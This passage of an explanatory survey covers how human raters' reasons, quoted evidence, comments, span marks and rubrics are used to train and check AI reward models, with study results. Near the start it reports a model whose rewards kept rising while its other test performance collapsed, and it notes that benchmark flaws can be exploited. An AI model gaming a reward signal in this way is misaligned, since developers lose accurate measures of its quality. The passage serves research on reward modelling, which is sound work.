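Raters' reasons are expensive to collect, and most preference datasets have none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a second model on comparisons that include human critiques, then uses it to predict how good a reward model's reasoning is on comparisons without critiques.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relied more heavily on AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference reason for every comparison, using raters' comments where HelpSteer3 supplied them and otherwise writing a reason to fit the recorded winner. The model being trained earned a reward only if it named the correct winner and its reasoning matched the reference.

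Their work also shows why reasons matter when training later systems. Two existing models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, predicted HelpSteer3 preferences with similar accuracy (74.1% and 74.7%). But among their correct choices, Qwen3-14B's reasoning failed to match the reference in 40.0% of cases and RRM-32B's in 59.0%. The researchers then used each as the reward model to train the same smaller language model. The smaller model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but when trained with RRM-32B, its performance on other tests collapsed even though its rewards also kept rising.

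Across the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only 0.37 with how well the trained systems performed, while the share of cases in which both the winner and the reason were right correlated 0.95. Both figures are imprecise because the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, several closely related. Training on reasons also had a smaller but direct benefit. Systems trained with the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 when the reward model was trained only on winners.

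Since Gemini wrote most of the references without any human reason to work from, a model can match them without agreeing with raters. Gemini also judged the matches, and unsurprisingly its own reasoning had the lowest mismatch rate on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's verdicts against human ones, and accept that several different reasons may justify the same choice. They argue that this matters little in practice because other strong models rarely differ from the references, but strong models may simply resemble one another. The improvement still suggests that a reward model can benefit from clear, specific reasons whether or not they describe what influenced a human rater.

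### Where reward models stand

The RewardBench scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. By May 2025 the best models scored above 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted that the test had flaws a model could exploit, such as consistent formatting differences between correct and incorrect maths answers. Between early 2025 and February 2026, the top score rose from about 70 to 87.1 on RM-Bench and from about 64 to 82.0 on JudgeBench. Both later scores came from the larger Qwen3 model trained on raters' reasons. On RewardBench 2, a harder replacement for the original test, several general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reached 92% or 93%. Newer models have appeared since and probably score higher.

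The most accurate of these models generate written reasoning before a judgment. That can take more than 100 times as much computation as producing a single number, which matters when a developer needs to judge millions of answers during training. Models that output only a number therefore remain useful, even though they are less accurate and provide no reasoning to check.

Progress has been much slower in predicting which answer people will choose. On PPE-Preference, which uses people's votes between chatbot answers, none of the models that Lai and colleagues tested exceeded 70% accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor. Better reasoning may not raise accuracy much. A model can find a calculation error that a rater missed, but it cannot reliably predict a vote that depends on the voter's taste or that the same person might not repeat.

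## Requiring raters to quote evidence: a case where reasons improved judgements

Some researchers use raters' written reasons to train reward models, but a developer could also ask for reasons just to make raters more careful, then discard them. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tested this approach in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) by having people judge whether web pages answered a search. Some raters also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their judgement. Those raters were much more accurate, even when the researchers ignored the copied sentences.

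### Judging web pages with and without an extract

The researchers used 700 web pages and 43 search topics from a yearly evaluation of search engines. Expert assessors had already marked each page as not relevant, relevant or highly relevant. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged the same pages on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". Five people judged each page under each of three designs, which produced over 10,000 judgements. The researchers let anyone take part and did not hide test questions among the tasks.

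In the first design, raters gave only a judgement. In the second, they also pasted in an extract from the page, or typed a standard sentence if the page's text had not helped them decide, which happened about 10% of the time. In the third, a reviewer saw another rater's judgement and extract, then confirmed or changed the judgement. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) analyse the same data more fully in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*. The table shows how often the results matched the experts' judgements, using the majority vote where five people judged a page.

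| Design | People per page | Accuracy, relevant or not | Accuracy, three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | 1 | 65% | 47% |
| Judgement and extract | 1 | 80% | 64% |
| Judgement and extract, then one reviewer | 2 | 85% | 75% |
| Judgement only | 5 | 84% | 74% |
| Judgement and extract | 5 | 92% | 84% |
| Judgement and extract, unusual extracts removed | 5 | 96% | 91% |
| Judgement and extract, then four reviewers | 5 | 96% | 93% |

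Raters who supplied extracts also agreed with one another more. Multi-rater kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.79 when the question was simply whether a page was relevant.

The design with extracts did better on every measure, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because these figures are hard to reconcile. A kappa of 0.61 means that two raters agreed on at least 80% of pages. If each was right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, they would have agreed on only about 55%. Shared mistakes could explain the higher agreement, but a majority vote does not remove those, and voting raised accuracy from 65% to 84%.

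The expert judgements were a reasonable standard. Raters saw current versions of the pages, while the experts had judged copies from 2009. One of the researchers judged 200 of the current pages without seeing the experts' answers and agreed with the experts 95% of the time on whether a page was relevant. In an earlier pilot that used a different set of expert judgements, the raters and the researcher agreed with each other but not with the experts. Nobody could work out why, because those experts had not recorded their reasons.

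### The time it took

Requiring an extract added little time once raters were used to the task. Raters who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds on average with an extract and 27 without. They were 8% of all raters but made about half the judgements. Their first few tasks took much longer, and they sped up more slowly when they had to find an extract.

Reviewers took about 26 seconds. At these speeds, one judgement with an extract followed by one review takes 55 seconds and is 85% accurate, compared with 135 seconds and 84% accuracy for five plain judgements.

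Quoting evidence can take more time than this. When Zaidan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2007, they had three people mark the words that showed whether a film review was positive or negative, and this doubled the time per review. Those people had to mark several phrases in each review, whereas the Mechanical Turk raters could stop at the first suitable passage.

### Why quoting might make raters more careful

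Raters paid per task can earn more by clicking answers at random than by reading the page. Requiring them to quote a passage removes most of that advantage, because finding one that seems to justify a random answer takes about as much work as judging the page honestly. Software can also check whether the passage appears on the page, so raters may expect to be caught if they make one up.

Kutlu and colleagues tested this explanation only indirectly, by comparing accuracy with and without extracts. A voting method that gives more weight to apparently reliable raters raised the accuracy of plain judgements from 84% to 86% but did not improve judgements with extracts, as one would expect if the extracts had already reduced careless answers.

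But requiring extracts may have changed who did the work instead of how they did it. Raters chose their own tasks, and the versions with and without extracts both paid five cents, so anyone hoping to earn money quickly had a good reason to skip the one with extracts. The researchers found similar shares of experienced raters in both versions, and accuracy was higher with extracts among both experienced raters (78.5% compared with 63%) and newcomers (74.7% compared with 61.5%). However, data loss limited this check to 43% of the judgements, and similar experience does not imply similar honesty. A developer hiring from an open website would benefit either way, but one with a fixed team would benefit only if requiring extracts made the same people more careful.

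### Using the extracts

The quoted passages let reviewers correct mistakes they would have missed if they had seen only the judgement. In one case, someone had searched for dogs to adopt. The first rater marked a page "definitely not relevant" but copied a passage that began with an explanation that the dogs listed there needed a new home. The reviewer saw the contradiction and correctly changed the judgement to "definitely relevant".

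McDonnell and colleagues report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first raters' errors and introduced none. These figures probably describe the combined verdict of four reviewers. First raters were right on 78% of pages, and correcting 82% of their errors would raise accuracy to 96%, which matches the accuracy with four reviewers. A single reviewer raised accuracy to only 85%.

The researchers also used the extracts to decide which judgements to count. For each page, software found the two most similar of the five extracts, rounded their similarity down to the nearest tenth, and used the result as a cut-off. If the closest pair had a similarity of 0.87, for example, the software kept every judgement whose extract was at least 0.8 similar to another. This filter raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. However, a 2018 follow-up by some of the same researchers found that it made results worse, so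 its benefit may depend on the task or the raters.

Extracts work less well for irrelevant pages, because one sentence can be enough to show that a page answers a search but not that it doesn't. Some raters copied a passage on an unrelated subject, and others wrote "N/A". Raters would have the same difficulty with AI answers. They can show that answer D gives bad advice about the wine stain by quoting the sentence that recommends a hot tumble dryer, but to show that an answer leaves out a necessary step, they have to describe what is missing.

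### Arguing over difficult sentences

An extract can only contain what is already in the text, but for some questions raters also need to explain how a rule applies. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked people whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The rules were not obvious, since working somewhere did not count as living there but holding national office did. A sentence about Bush and his secretary of state therefore implied that Bush had lived in the United States, because only a national leader would have one.

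In one experiment, 51 people only answered ten such questions. Another 116 answered each question, wrote an argument for their answer, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their mind. The first group was 59% accurate. The second was 66% accurate before reading the opposing arguments and 71% afterwards.

The first seven points appear to come from having to write an argument, which would help whether raters wrote free text or quoted evidence. But people in the second group also read an opposing argument after each question, and may have learned something that helped with later ones. Drapeau and colleagues could not separate these effects, or rule out that a different kind of person had stayed with the longer task.

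In an early version, reading other people's arguments led almost as many people to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one. The researchers therefore looked for people who could tell good arguments from bad ones. Questions from the law school admission test did not identify these people reliably, but a formula that estimates a text's reading level did. People whose own arguments during training usually scored above the median on this formula were 78% accurate after reconsidering their answers. Because the researchers chose this filter after trying several on the same task, it might work less well on another.

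The complete system used this filter and asked for arguments only when nobody had yet written one for that answer. It reached 84% accuracy on 20 difficult sentences, compared with 64% when the same money was spent on more answers without arguments. Those extra answers stopped helping after the first three or four people, because most people were wrong about some sentences. A good argument from one person in the minority can correct the majority's mistake.

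In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) replaced the single written argument with live discussion between workers. They report that, on the same kind of question, discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems based on argument.

### How evidence differs from a reason for a preference

These tasks were very different from those in the jam and poster studies, where writing reasons seemed to make choices worse. Experts can mostly agree on whether a page answers a search, or whether a sentence implies that someone lived in a country, and the evidence is in the text. Raters need to find that evidence to judge accurately, so searching for a supporting passage is already part of the task, whereas someone explaining why they like a painting has no such passage to find.

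The form of the reason probably matters too. Kutlu and colleagues chose extracts over free text partly because of guidance Omar Alonso published in 2009. Alonso found that when comments were compulsory, many workers submitted unhelpful text that software could not easily filter out, so he recommended making comments optional. In a 2017 image-labelling study by Chang and others, asking workers to justify their answers did not by itself improve accuracy. *MicroTalk* suggests that free text can help, but its workers had passed a test on the rules and could earn a bonus for good arguments.

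No experiment here compared extracts with free text on the same pages, so the advantage of extracts over other kinds of reason is only inferred from separate studies. Kutlu and colleagues also note that they tested only one kind of task. Some raters asked for a comment box to explain things an extract could not show, such as why a page of maps was useful.

Much of what people judge in AI answers is partly checkable, like the relevance of a search result, and partly a matter of taste, like the flavour of a jam. For a long answer about medicine, a developer could ask raters to quote any statement they consider false, then have a doctor check only those statements. For tone, the developer could let raters choose the answer they prefer without giving evidence, since nobody could check whether a quoted sentence was warm enough.

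### Reasons as an audit

Developers also use reasons to find careless raters when there is no correct answer. Meta did this for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Raters chose the best of four answers according to their own opinions, so Meta could not check their choices against a correct answer (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

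Every rater first completed ten training conversations and explained every choice. They worked in groups of about 500. Auditors graded a sample of each group's explanations as high, medium or low quality, and the group could start the main work only if at least 85% of the sample was medium or high. About 9% of the training tasks were attention tests. In one, the user asked for an essay for a school science project, and three of the four answers were a recipe, a joke and something about a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave.

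In the main phase, Meta asked for reasons on 28% of judgements. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or seemed to have used AI to write their explanations. Over the whole project it removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks. Zhang, Milli and colleagues do not say how many of them were removed for poor explanations and how many for failing attention tests.

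A reason that mentions a detail found only in answer B is good evidence that the rater read B, even if that detail didn't cause the choice. But a rater who read all four answers carefully and could only say that B sounded right might fail the audit. If that happens often, the audit will favour people who are good at explaining themselves, and their preferences may differ from other people's.

Asking raters to explain only some of their judgements limits the extra work and should still encourage care, provided they cannot predict which ones they will have to explain.

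### When a language model can supply the reason

All of these checks rely on a convincing reason being hard to fake. Let h be the seconds needed to do a task honestly, f the seconds needed to fake it, q the probability of being caught, and L what a rater loses if caught, measured in seconds of paid work. For someone paid per task, cheating saves time on average when

f + q × L < h

A plain click takes a second or two, so cheating is tempting unless the developer checks carefully. Requiring an extract raises the time needed to fake a task (f) until it is close to the time needed to do it honestly (h). A language model lowers f again, because it can find a passage or write a paragraph of reasons almost at once. If faking a task takes 5 seconds and doing it honestly takes 29, the chance of being caught (q) times the penalty (L) must exceed the 24 seconds saved to make cheating not worthwhile.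 If the developer catches 2% of fakes, the penalty must be worth more than 20 minutes of work. Losing the job would normally be a much bigger loss than that, so even weak detection could deter people. But if AI-written reasons look the same as human ones, q is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

Some raters do take this shortcut. In September 2026, Cox reported for the news site 404 Media, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that the agencies involved managed more than 10,000 contractors, and describes audits for AI use. The dismissals show that the threat of losing the job does not deter everyone, but they cannot show how common the practice is, since they include only people who were caught.

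Language models would weaken some of the older checks more than others. The filter in *MicroTalk* would now be easy to pass, because a model can write at whatever reading level the formula scores highly. Meta's auditors could still reject vague or repeated text, but a model given all four answers can write a specific reason for choosing any of them. Removing raters on suspicion of using a model may also punish honest ones. Meta required reasons in English even from people judging answers in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and some of them may have wanted a model's help only with the English.

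Quoted evidence keeps part of its value even if a rater uses a model to find it. If a page contains the quoted passage and the passage answers the search, the page is relevant either way. A reviewer can still check the passage, though the developer can no longer assume that the first rater read the page. Preferences can't be checked in the same way. If a rater lets a model choose the better answer and explain why, the developer gets the model's opinion instead of the human opinion they paid for.

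## Training on written feedback and detailed marks

Raters who describe what is wrong with an AI answer, or how to fix it, give other people something to check, much as raters do when they quote a passage from a web page. In the wine example, someone who reads only answer C might write "cut the three paragraphs about chemistry". This comment is about the answer itself, so the rater doesn't need to know what caused a preference, as they would when explaining why they prefer A to C. A developer can test the comment by making the change and asking other people whether the result is better. Comments can still be unreliable, because raters may notice different faults, miss the most serious one or describe a fault too vaguely for anyone to fix.

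### From a comment to a better answer

A Bradley-Terry model learns from winners and losers, so it cannot use a comment directly. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, got around this by having a language model act on the comments. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes an answer and a person comments on it.
2. A model reads the request, the answer and the comment, and writes several revisions.
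3. Software selects the revision that seems to follow the comment best.
4. The developer trains a model to produce that revision from the request alone.

The last step leaves the first answer and the comment out of the model's input, so the model has to learn to give the improved answer straight away.

The researchers wrote the comments themselves, on InstructGPT's summaries of 100 Reddit posts. InstructGPT then wrote 20 revisions of each summary. Software converted the comment and the revisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and selected the revision closest to the comment. After training on the 100 selected revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries of new posts that won 51% of comparisons with the Reddit users' own, counting ties as half. GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries won 44%, and InstructGPT won 35%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap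 between training on revised and unrevised summaries could be due to chance. The researchers also judged the final summaries themselves.

Models of the time had difficulty revising text from a comment. When Scheurer and colleagues told models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence in 38.5% of cases, and the next largest did so in fewer than 9%.

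In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), the team collected comments on 5,000 summaries from 31 experienced raters. For each post, the same rater chose between two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. This time an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions and also selected one. The researchers asked it whether each revision was an improvement that followed the comment, and scored the revision by

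score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They averaged this over five wordings of the question and kept the highest-scoring revision. The table shows how often people preferred each system's summaries to the raters' own.

| System | Who wrote the training summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | – | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on unrevised summaries | A model | 27.3% |
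| GPT-3 trained on ideal summaries | Raters | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions that used raters' comments | A model | 31.3% |

The win rates are lower than in 2022 because the human summaries were better. People preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time. Training on revisions scored higher, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and in a second evaluation revisions beat ideal summaries by only 36.0% to 35.4%. Raters' comments were therefore about as useful as summaries they wrote themselves, and took almost as long to write (183 seconds versus 196).

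With only 100 comments, the 2022 result did not recur. GPT-3 won 19.6% of comparisons whether it was trained on revised or unrevised summaries, a lower rate than the instruction-trained model's. Part of the reason may be that the 2022 raters were told to suggest ways to improve the summary, while the 2023 raters could describe its main fault however they liked. A comment such as "mention that she had already apologised" resembles the improved summary, but "this misses the point of the post" does not, so choosing the revision closest to the comment did no better than choosing at random on the new data. But the researchers had also changed the judges, the test posts and the training settings, so they could not isolate the effect of the comments.

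### How much the comment adds

A model may improve its answer simply because someone asks it to try again. To check this, Scheurer and colleagues had the model revise some summaries without seeing the rater's comment. People then compared each revision with the first summary and judged whether it fixed the main fault the rater had named.

| Version | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the named fault |
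|---|---|---|
| Revision without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five revisions with the comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Summary written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Most of the improvement in a single revision came from the model trying again. Adding the comment raised the win rate by 4.5 points, only about one and a half times the standard error. The comment had a much clearer effect on whether the model fixed the named fault. Fixing the fault one rater considers most important may not make a summary much better for other readers.

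Length may have mattered more than the comments. On a separate set of posts, the longest of the five revisions beat a random one 65% of the time, while the one the model selected did so 56% of the time. Complaints about missing information made up 77% of raters' comments, so longer revisions may often have supplied what was missing.

The same raters provided both comments and binary preferences, which allows a rough comparison. A choice between two summaries took 62 seconds, about a third of the time for a comment, so 5,000 choices take about 85 hours and 5,000 comments about 253. The researchers trained a reward model on the choices and had it pick the best of 64 summaries by the instruction-trained model. Its picks won 45.1% of comparisons with human summaries, against 36.0% for the model trained on revisions. The choices gave better results for less of the raters' time, but generating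 64 summaries for every post takes far more computation than generating one.

When the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, the win rate rose to 50.8%. This suggests that the comments contained information the choices did not. The researchers would have needed to test the same combination with revisions made without comments to confirm this.

How a developer uses the comments also matters. Scheurer and colleagues trained another version of GPT-3 to write the rater's comment before the revision, and its win rate was only 26.1%. NVIDIA had a similar problem when it trained a reward model to write out raters' reasons word for word.

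### Thumbs, comments and corrections from the same people

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, compared several kinds of feedback in the same conversations. Workers on Mechanical Turk asked chatbots that could search the internet for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they wrote what was wrong and chose whether to write a better search query, select the part of the search results that the chatbot should have used, or write a better reply.

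The researchers trained two of Meta's chatbots on each kind of feedback, all of it written by people. The table shows the share of the trained chatbots' replies that workers marked as good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments on what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
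| Fixes to whichever step had failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Fixes to the failed step, and satisfactory or not | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Comments helped least, although a comment can carry far more information than a thumbs-down. The training method probably explains much of this. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbots to predict the worker's complaint, hoping this would help them write better replies. This training doesn't include examples of replies that deal with the complaint. Xu and colleagues note that the same comments might be more useful with another method, such as the one Scheurer and colleagues had just proposed.

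The result for "satisfactory or not" also depends on the method. The figures in the table come from a system that steers the chatbot, word by word, away from the kinds of replies people disliked. When the researchers used the same marks only to pick the best of several finished replies, the share of good replies was 36.1% for BlenderBot 2 and 53.7% for SeeKeR.

For both chatbots, training on fixes to the failed step worked better than training on rewritten replies. Each fix showed the developer which part of the system to correct and gave that part an example to learn from. The worker's task was also narrow. A worker who can see that the chatbot searched for "gravel" instead of "gravel for a steep driveway" can correct the search without writing a good answer about driveways.

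The study includes one indirect check of the quality of this feedback. The software used each fix in the next turn of the conversation, so good feedback should have let even a poor chatbot finish its task. Three other workers reviewed each conversation, and a majority judged the task complete in 90.4% of cases.

Feedback on one model's answers can also help train a different model. Xu and colleagues report that BlenderBot 3, a much larger chatbot trained partly on these fixes, gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a language model of the same size that was given only five examples. However, BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other conversations.

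### Marking the faulty passage

A comment on a long answer may not make clear which sentence it refers to. Raters can instead highlight the faulty passage, as translators do when they mark errors. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark three kinds of error in a model's answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unsupported statements, and missing information.

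Wu and colleagues had two people mark errors in each of 300 answers. The raters rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly often on whether a given sentence contained a false statement. The researchers therefore counted a whole sentence as false if a rater had marked any part of it as false. For irrelevant text, they used smaller units, split at commas and semicolons. With these units, raters agreed more about each kind of error than they did when comparing whole answers, which the researchers attribute to the more concrete definitions.

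They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The models for irrelevance and false statements give +1 to a unit without an error and −1 to a unit with one, and the model for missing information gives one score to the whole answer. The total, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, is

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × completeness

where relevance and accuracy are the sums over all units. Suppose an answer tells the user to rinse the wine stain in cold water and then, in a second sentence, to put the shirt in a hot tumble dryer. The accuracy model would give +0.5 at the end of the first sentence and −0.5 at the end of the second, so the training procedure can tell which one was wrong. An ordinary reward model would give a single number at the end of the answer.

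The researchers also trained an ordinary reward model on the same raters' preferences between pairs of whole answers, and it predicted new preferences with only 57.2% accuracy. The completeness model, which also compared pairs, predicted which answer had less missing information with 70.9% accuracy.

In a test on 200 questions, people found fewer errors of every kind in answers from the system trained on marks. When they compared whole answers, they preferred that system in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That 6-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. Training on marks clearly reduced the errors raters had marked, but the evidence that people liked the answers better overall is weak.

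A developer also can't learn from the marks how much each kind of error matters. Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and the choice had large effects. Without the relevance model, the system copied so much from its source texts that its answers became 76% longer.

Marking and correcting errors took raters more time per answer than comparing answers did. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but raters marked and corrected only one answer in that time, while those giving preferences compared four.

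In a separate experiment, an automatic toxicity detector replaced the human raters. Scoring each sentence as the model wrote it reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the detector scored only the finished text. Because both methods used the same detector, this is better evidence that knowing where a fault occurs helps training, but the experiment did not test whether people mark the right places.

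### From marks to small edits

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues combined raters' marks with model-written revisions in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Raters read two long answers by Llama-3.1-8B, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to say why. The same Llama model then rewrote one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite produced a pair of nearly identical answers, with the newer version treated as the better one.

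The list of boxes came from an earlier trial in which three raters explained their marks in their own words. The researchers grouped those explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. In the main study, raters marked an average of 4.7 passages they disliked per answer but only 0.5 they liked.

Four raters judged the same 100 items. Their kappa for which answer was better was 0.47, but they hardly ever marked exactly the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this was not real disagreement, because nobody had asked raters to mark every fault, and they might have accepted one another's marks. That is plausible, but the study did not test it by showing each rater the others' marks and asking which ones they agreed with. Marking may also have affected the kappa for preferences, since raters chose the better answer only after explaining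 good and bad points in the answers.

The full task took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. Scheurer and colleagues had found that writing a comment took three times as long as making a choice. Their raters judged short summaries, while CH-Wang's raters had to read two long answers and a source document for either task, so marking added relatively little time.

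To compare the trained models, four people made 263 judgements of their answers to new requests. The researchers converted these into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry values on a different scale:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The model trained on the small edits had a rating of 1,634 and the one trained on raters' preferences had 1,465, so the first should beat the second about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. Training on pairs of original and fully rewritten answers gave a rating of 1,612, so splitting the rewrite into small steps added little, if anything.

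In this comparison, any gain from Llama's rewriting looks like a gain from the marks. The system trained on preferences learned from pairs of ordinary answers, while the other systems learned from answers that Llama had tried to improve. In Scheurer's study, most of the improvement from a single revision occurred even when the model received no comment. CH-Wang and colleagues would need to have Llama rewrite its answers without seeing the marks to show how much the human part contributed. They suggest that a language model could also supply the marks, but they did not test this.

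People can also do the rewriting, as they did for HelpSteer3 and Llama 3. An edit shows exactly what the rater wanted, and the developer doesn't need a model to interpret it. But CH-Wang and colleagues consider editing mentally demanding and hard to do at scale. In Scheurer's study, editing took barely longer than commenting, but an ideal summary there had at most 48 tokens (words or parts of words). The difference would probably be larger for an answer of several paragraphs.

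### When more detail made the reward model worse

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* that detailed feedback can also do harm. They used about 5,000 AI-generated images, each scored by nine people from 1 to 4 for how well it suited its prompt. One reward model learned to predict the average score directly. Others first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined these predictions into an overall score.

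The model trained directly on overall scores predicted people's judgements of new images better than the models trained on detailed scores. It also needed much less rating time, if each quality takes as long to score as the whole image. Some qualities are quicker to judge, though. When the researchers timed people comparing pairs of images, an overall choice took 53 seconds and a choice about brightness took 18, but all eight questions about image quality together took 186.

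People had supplied only the overall scores, while other AI models had scored the 12 qualities, so the experiment changed who gave the feedback as well as how detailed it was. Collins and colleagues list this as a possible cause of the poor result. They also suggest that their method of combining the qualities was too simple, that averaging scores for different uses of an image hid real differences, and that the 12 qualities may not have been the ones people cared about.

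To test the last explanation, they replaced human scores with a fixed rule based on three qualities: whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. The detailed model now did better than the direct one when it learned those three qualities. Learning additional qualities barely helped, and leaving out the right ones made its performance much worse. The choice of qualities can therefore decide the result, but this test doesn't show that it did so in the first experiment. The rule used the AI models' own scores, so there was no mismatch with human judgement.

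Human raters also struggled with the detailed questions. When they compared images picked by the direct and detailed reward models, they were unsure which was better overall in 49.5% of cases, and their remaining choices split almost evenly between the two models. They were unsure which was more disturbing in 83.2% of cases and which was funnier in 98.6%, probably because most of the images were neither. Asking about qualities that don't apply takes raters' time and encourages them to guess. Building the list of qualities from what raters mention unprompted, as CH-Wang and colleagues did, makes irrelevant questions less likely, though raters may leave out qualities they can't put into words.

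### Simulated raters

Using real people to compare many kinds of feedback is expensive, so some researchers simulate the raters. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), software supplied six kinds of feedback on the behaviour of simulated robots and cars: scores from 1 to 10, comparisons of two examples, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of bad behaviour, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons of such groups. The software had access to the true reward, so the researchers could add any amount of error.

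Without added error, several kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. Scores for groups of situations were among the best and held up well when errors were added, more so than ordinary scores and comparisons. Moderate error sometimes improved the trained robots' behaviour, particularly when they learned from corrections. The researchers suspect that the error kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

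These results cannot show which kind of feedback people give most reliably, because the researchers gave the simulated raters a comparable amount of error in every format. People's accuracy varies with the format. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, comparing was far more accurate than estimating in some tasks and only slightly more accurate in others. If people are much worse at scoring groups of situations than at comparing examples, scoring could lose the advantage it had in the simulation.

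The simulated errors were also mostly random, whereas human errors can be systematic, as when many raters share a liking for tidy headings. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find realistic error levels for each format.

### A proof about perfect raters

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume that raters make no errors at all, and prove that comparisons can then reveal more about a reward than demonstrations or corrections can. They suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If Φ is the list of an option's feature values and w the list of weights, then each preference tells the developer that

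w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0

Suppose a cleaning answer has only two features, its number of correct steps and its length. Answers A and C contain the same steps, but C is longer. If a rater prefers A, the weight for length cannot be positive, which rules out half of all possible weights. Each further preference may rule out more.

A demonstration shows that one course of action is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, while a correction shows only that it is better than one of them. Comparisons can include any two courses of action, even from different starting points. Unlimited comparisons would therefore reveal everything that demonstrations and corrections do, and more.

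The order changes when feedback is scarce. With five pieces of each kind of feedback in a small simulated world, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each demonstration implies many comparisons, while a single comparison or correction rules out only one set of weights.

The proof has little bearing on real raters. If a rater prefers the worse option even once, the inequality points the wrong way and rules out the true weights. Practical reward models therefore use probabilities, which allow for errors. In the proof, comparisons also reveal more than corrections because they can be made across starting points. In chatbot training, the starting point is the user's request, and raters normally compare two answers to the same request. Under that restriction, unlimited comparisons and unlimited corrections would reveal the same things. Comparing answers to different requests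 might help with the trade-offs that Whitfill and Slocum describe, but people may find it hard to decide whether a good wine-stain answer is better than a good poem.

### Comments from users

All the human feedback in these experiments came from researchers or people they paid. Chatbot users also comment on answers, often without being asked, with replies such as "but the shirt is wool". These replies cost the developer nothing and come from the person who wanted the answer. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier system, the "self-feeding chatbot", that estimated from people's replies whether they were satisfied and learned from that.

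A developer has to interpret these replies before training on them. The remark about wool could be a complaint that the chatbot ignored something the user had said earlier, or it could be new information. If the developer uses a language model to classify the remark, the label depends partly on the model, even though a person wrote the words. Silence is even harder to interpret, since a user may leave because the answer worked or because it was useless.

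Asking users for more detail would make their feedback clearer, but might drive them away. For this reason, Xu and colleagues expect lighter or more natural forms of feedback to work best with the public. They also warn that some users may deliberately teach a chatbot false or offensive things. Wu and colleagues carefully controlled the quality of their raters' marks, and they note that a public system would receive much noisier feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest a more informative version of the thumbs-down button, which would let the person who asked the question highlight the passages they dislike. This would show the developer where the problem is without the user having to explain it.

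## Experts' written criteria: rubrics in testing and training

Raters usually give reasons after reading the answers they are judging. With a rubric, an expert writes the reasons beforehand, as a list of what a good answer to a question should and should not contain. Another person or a language model then checks each answer against the list. The checker only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, not explain a preference.

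A small rubric for the wine-stain question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to rinse the stain in cold water | 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
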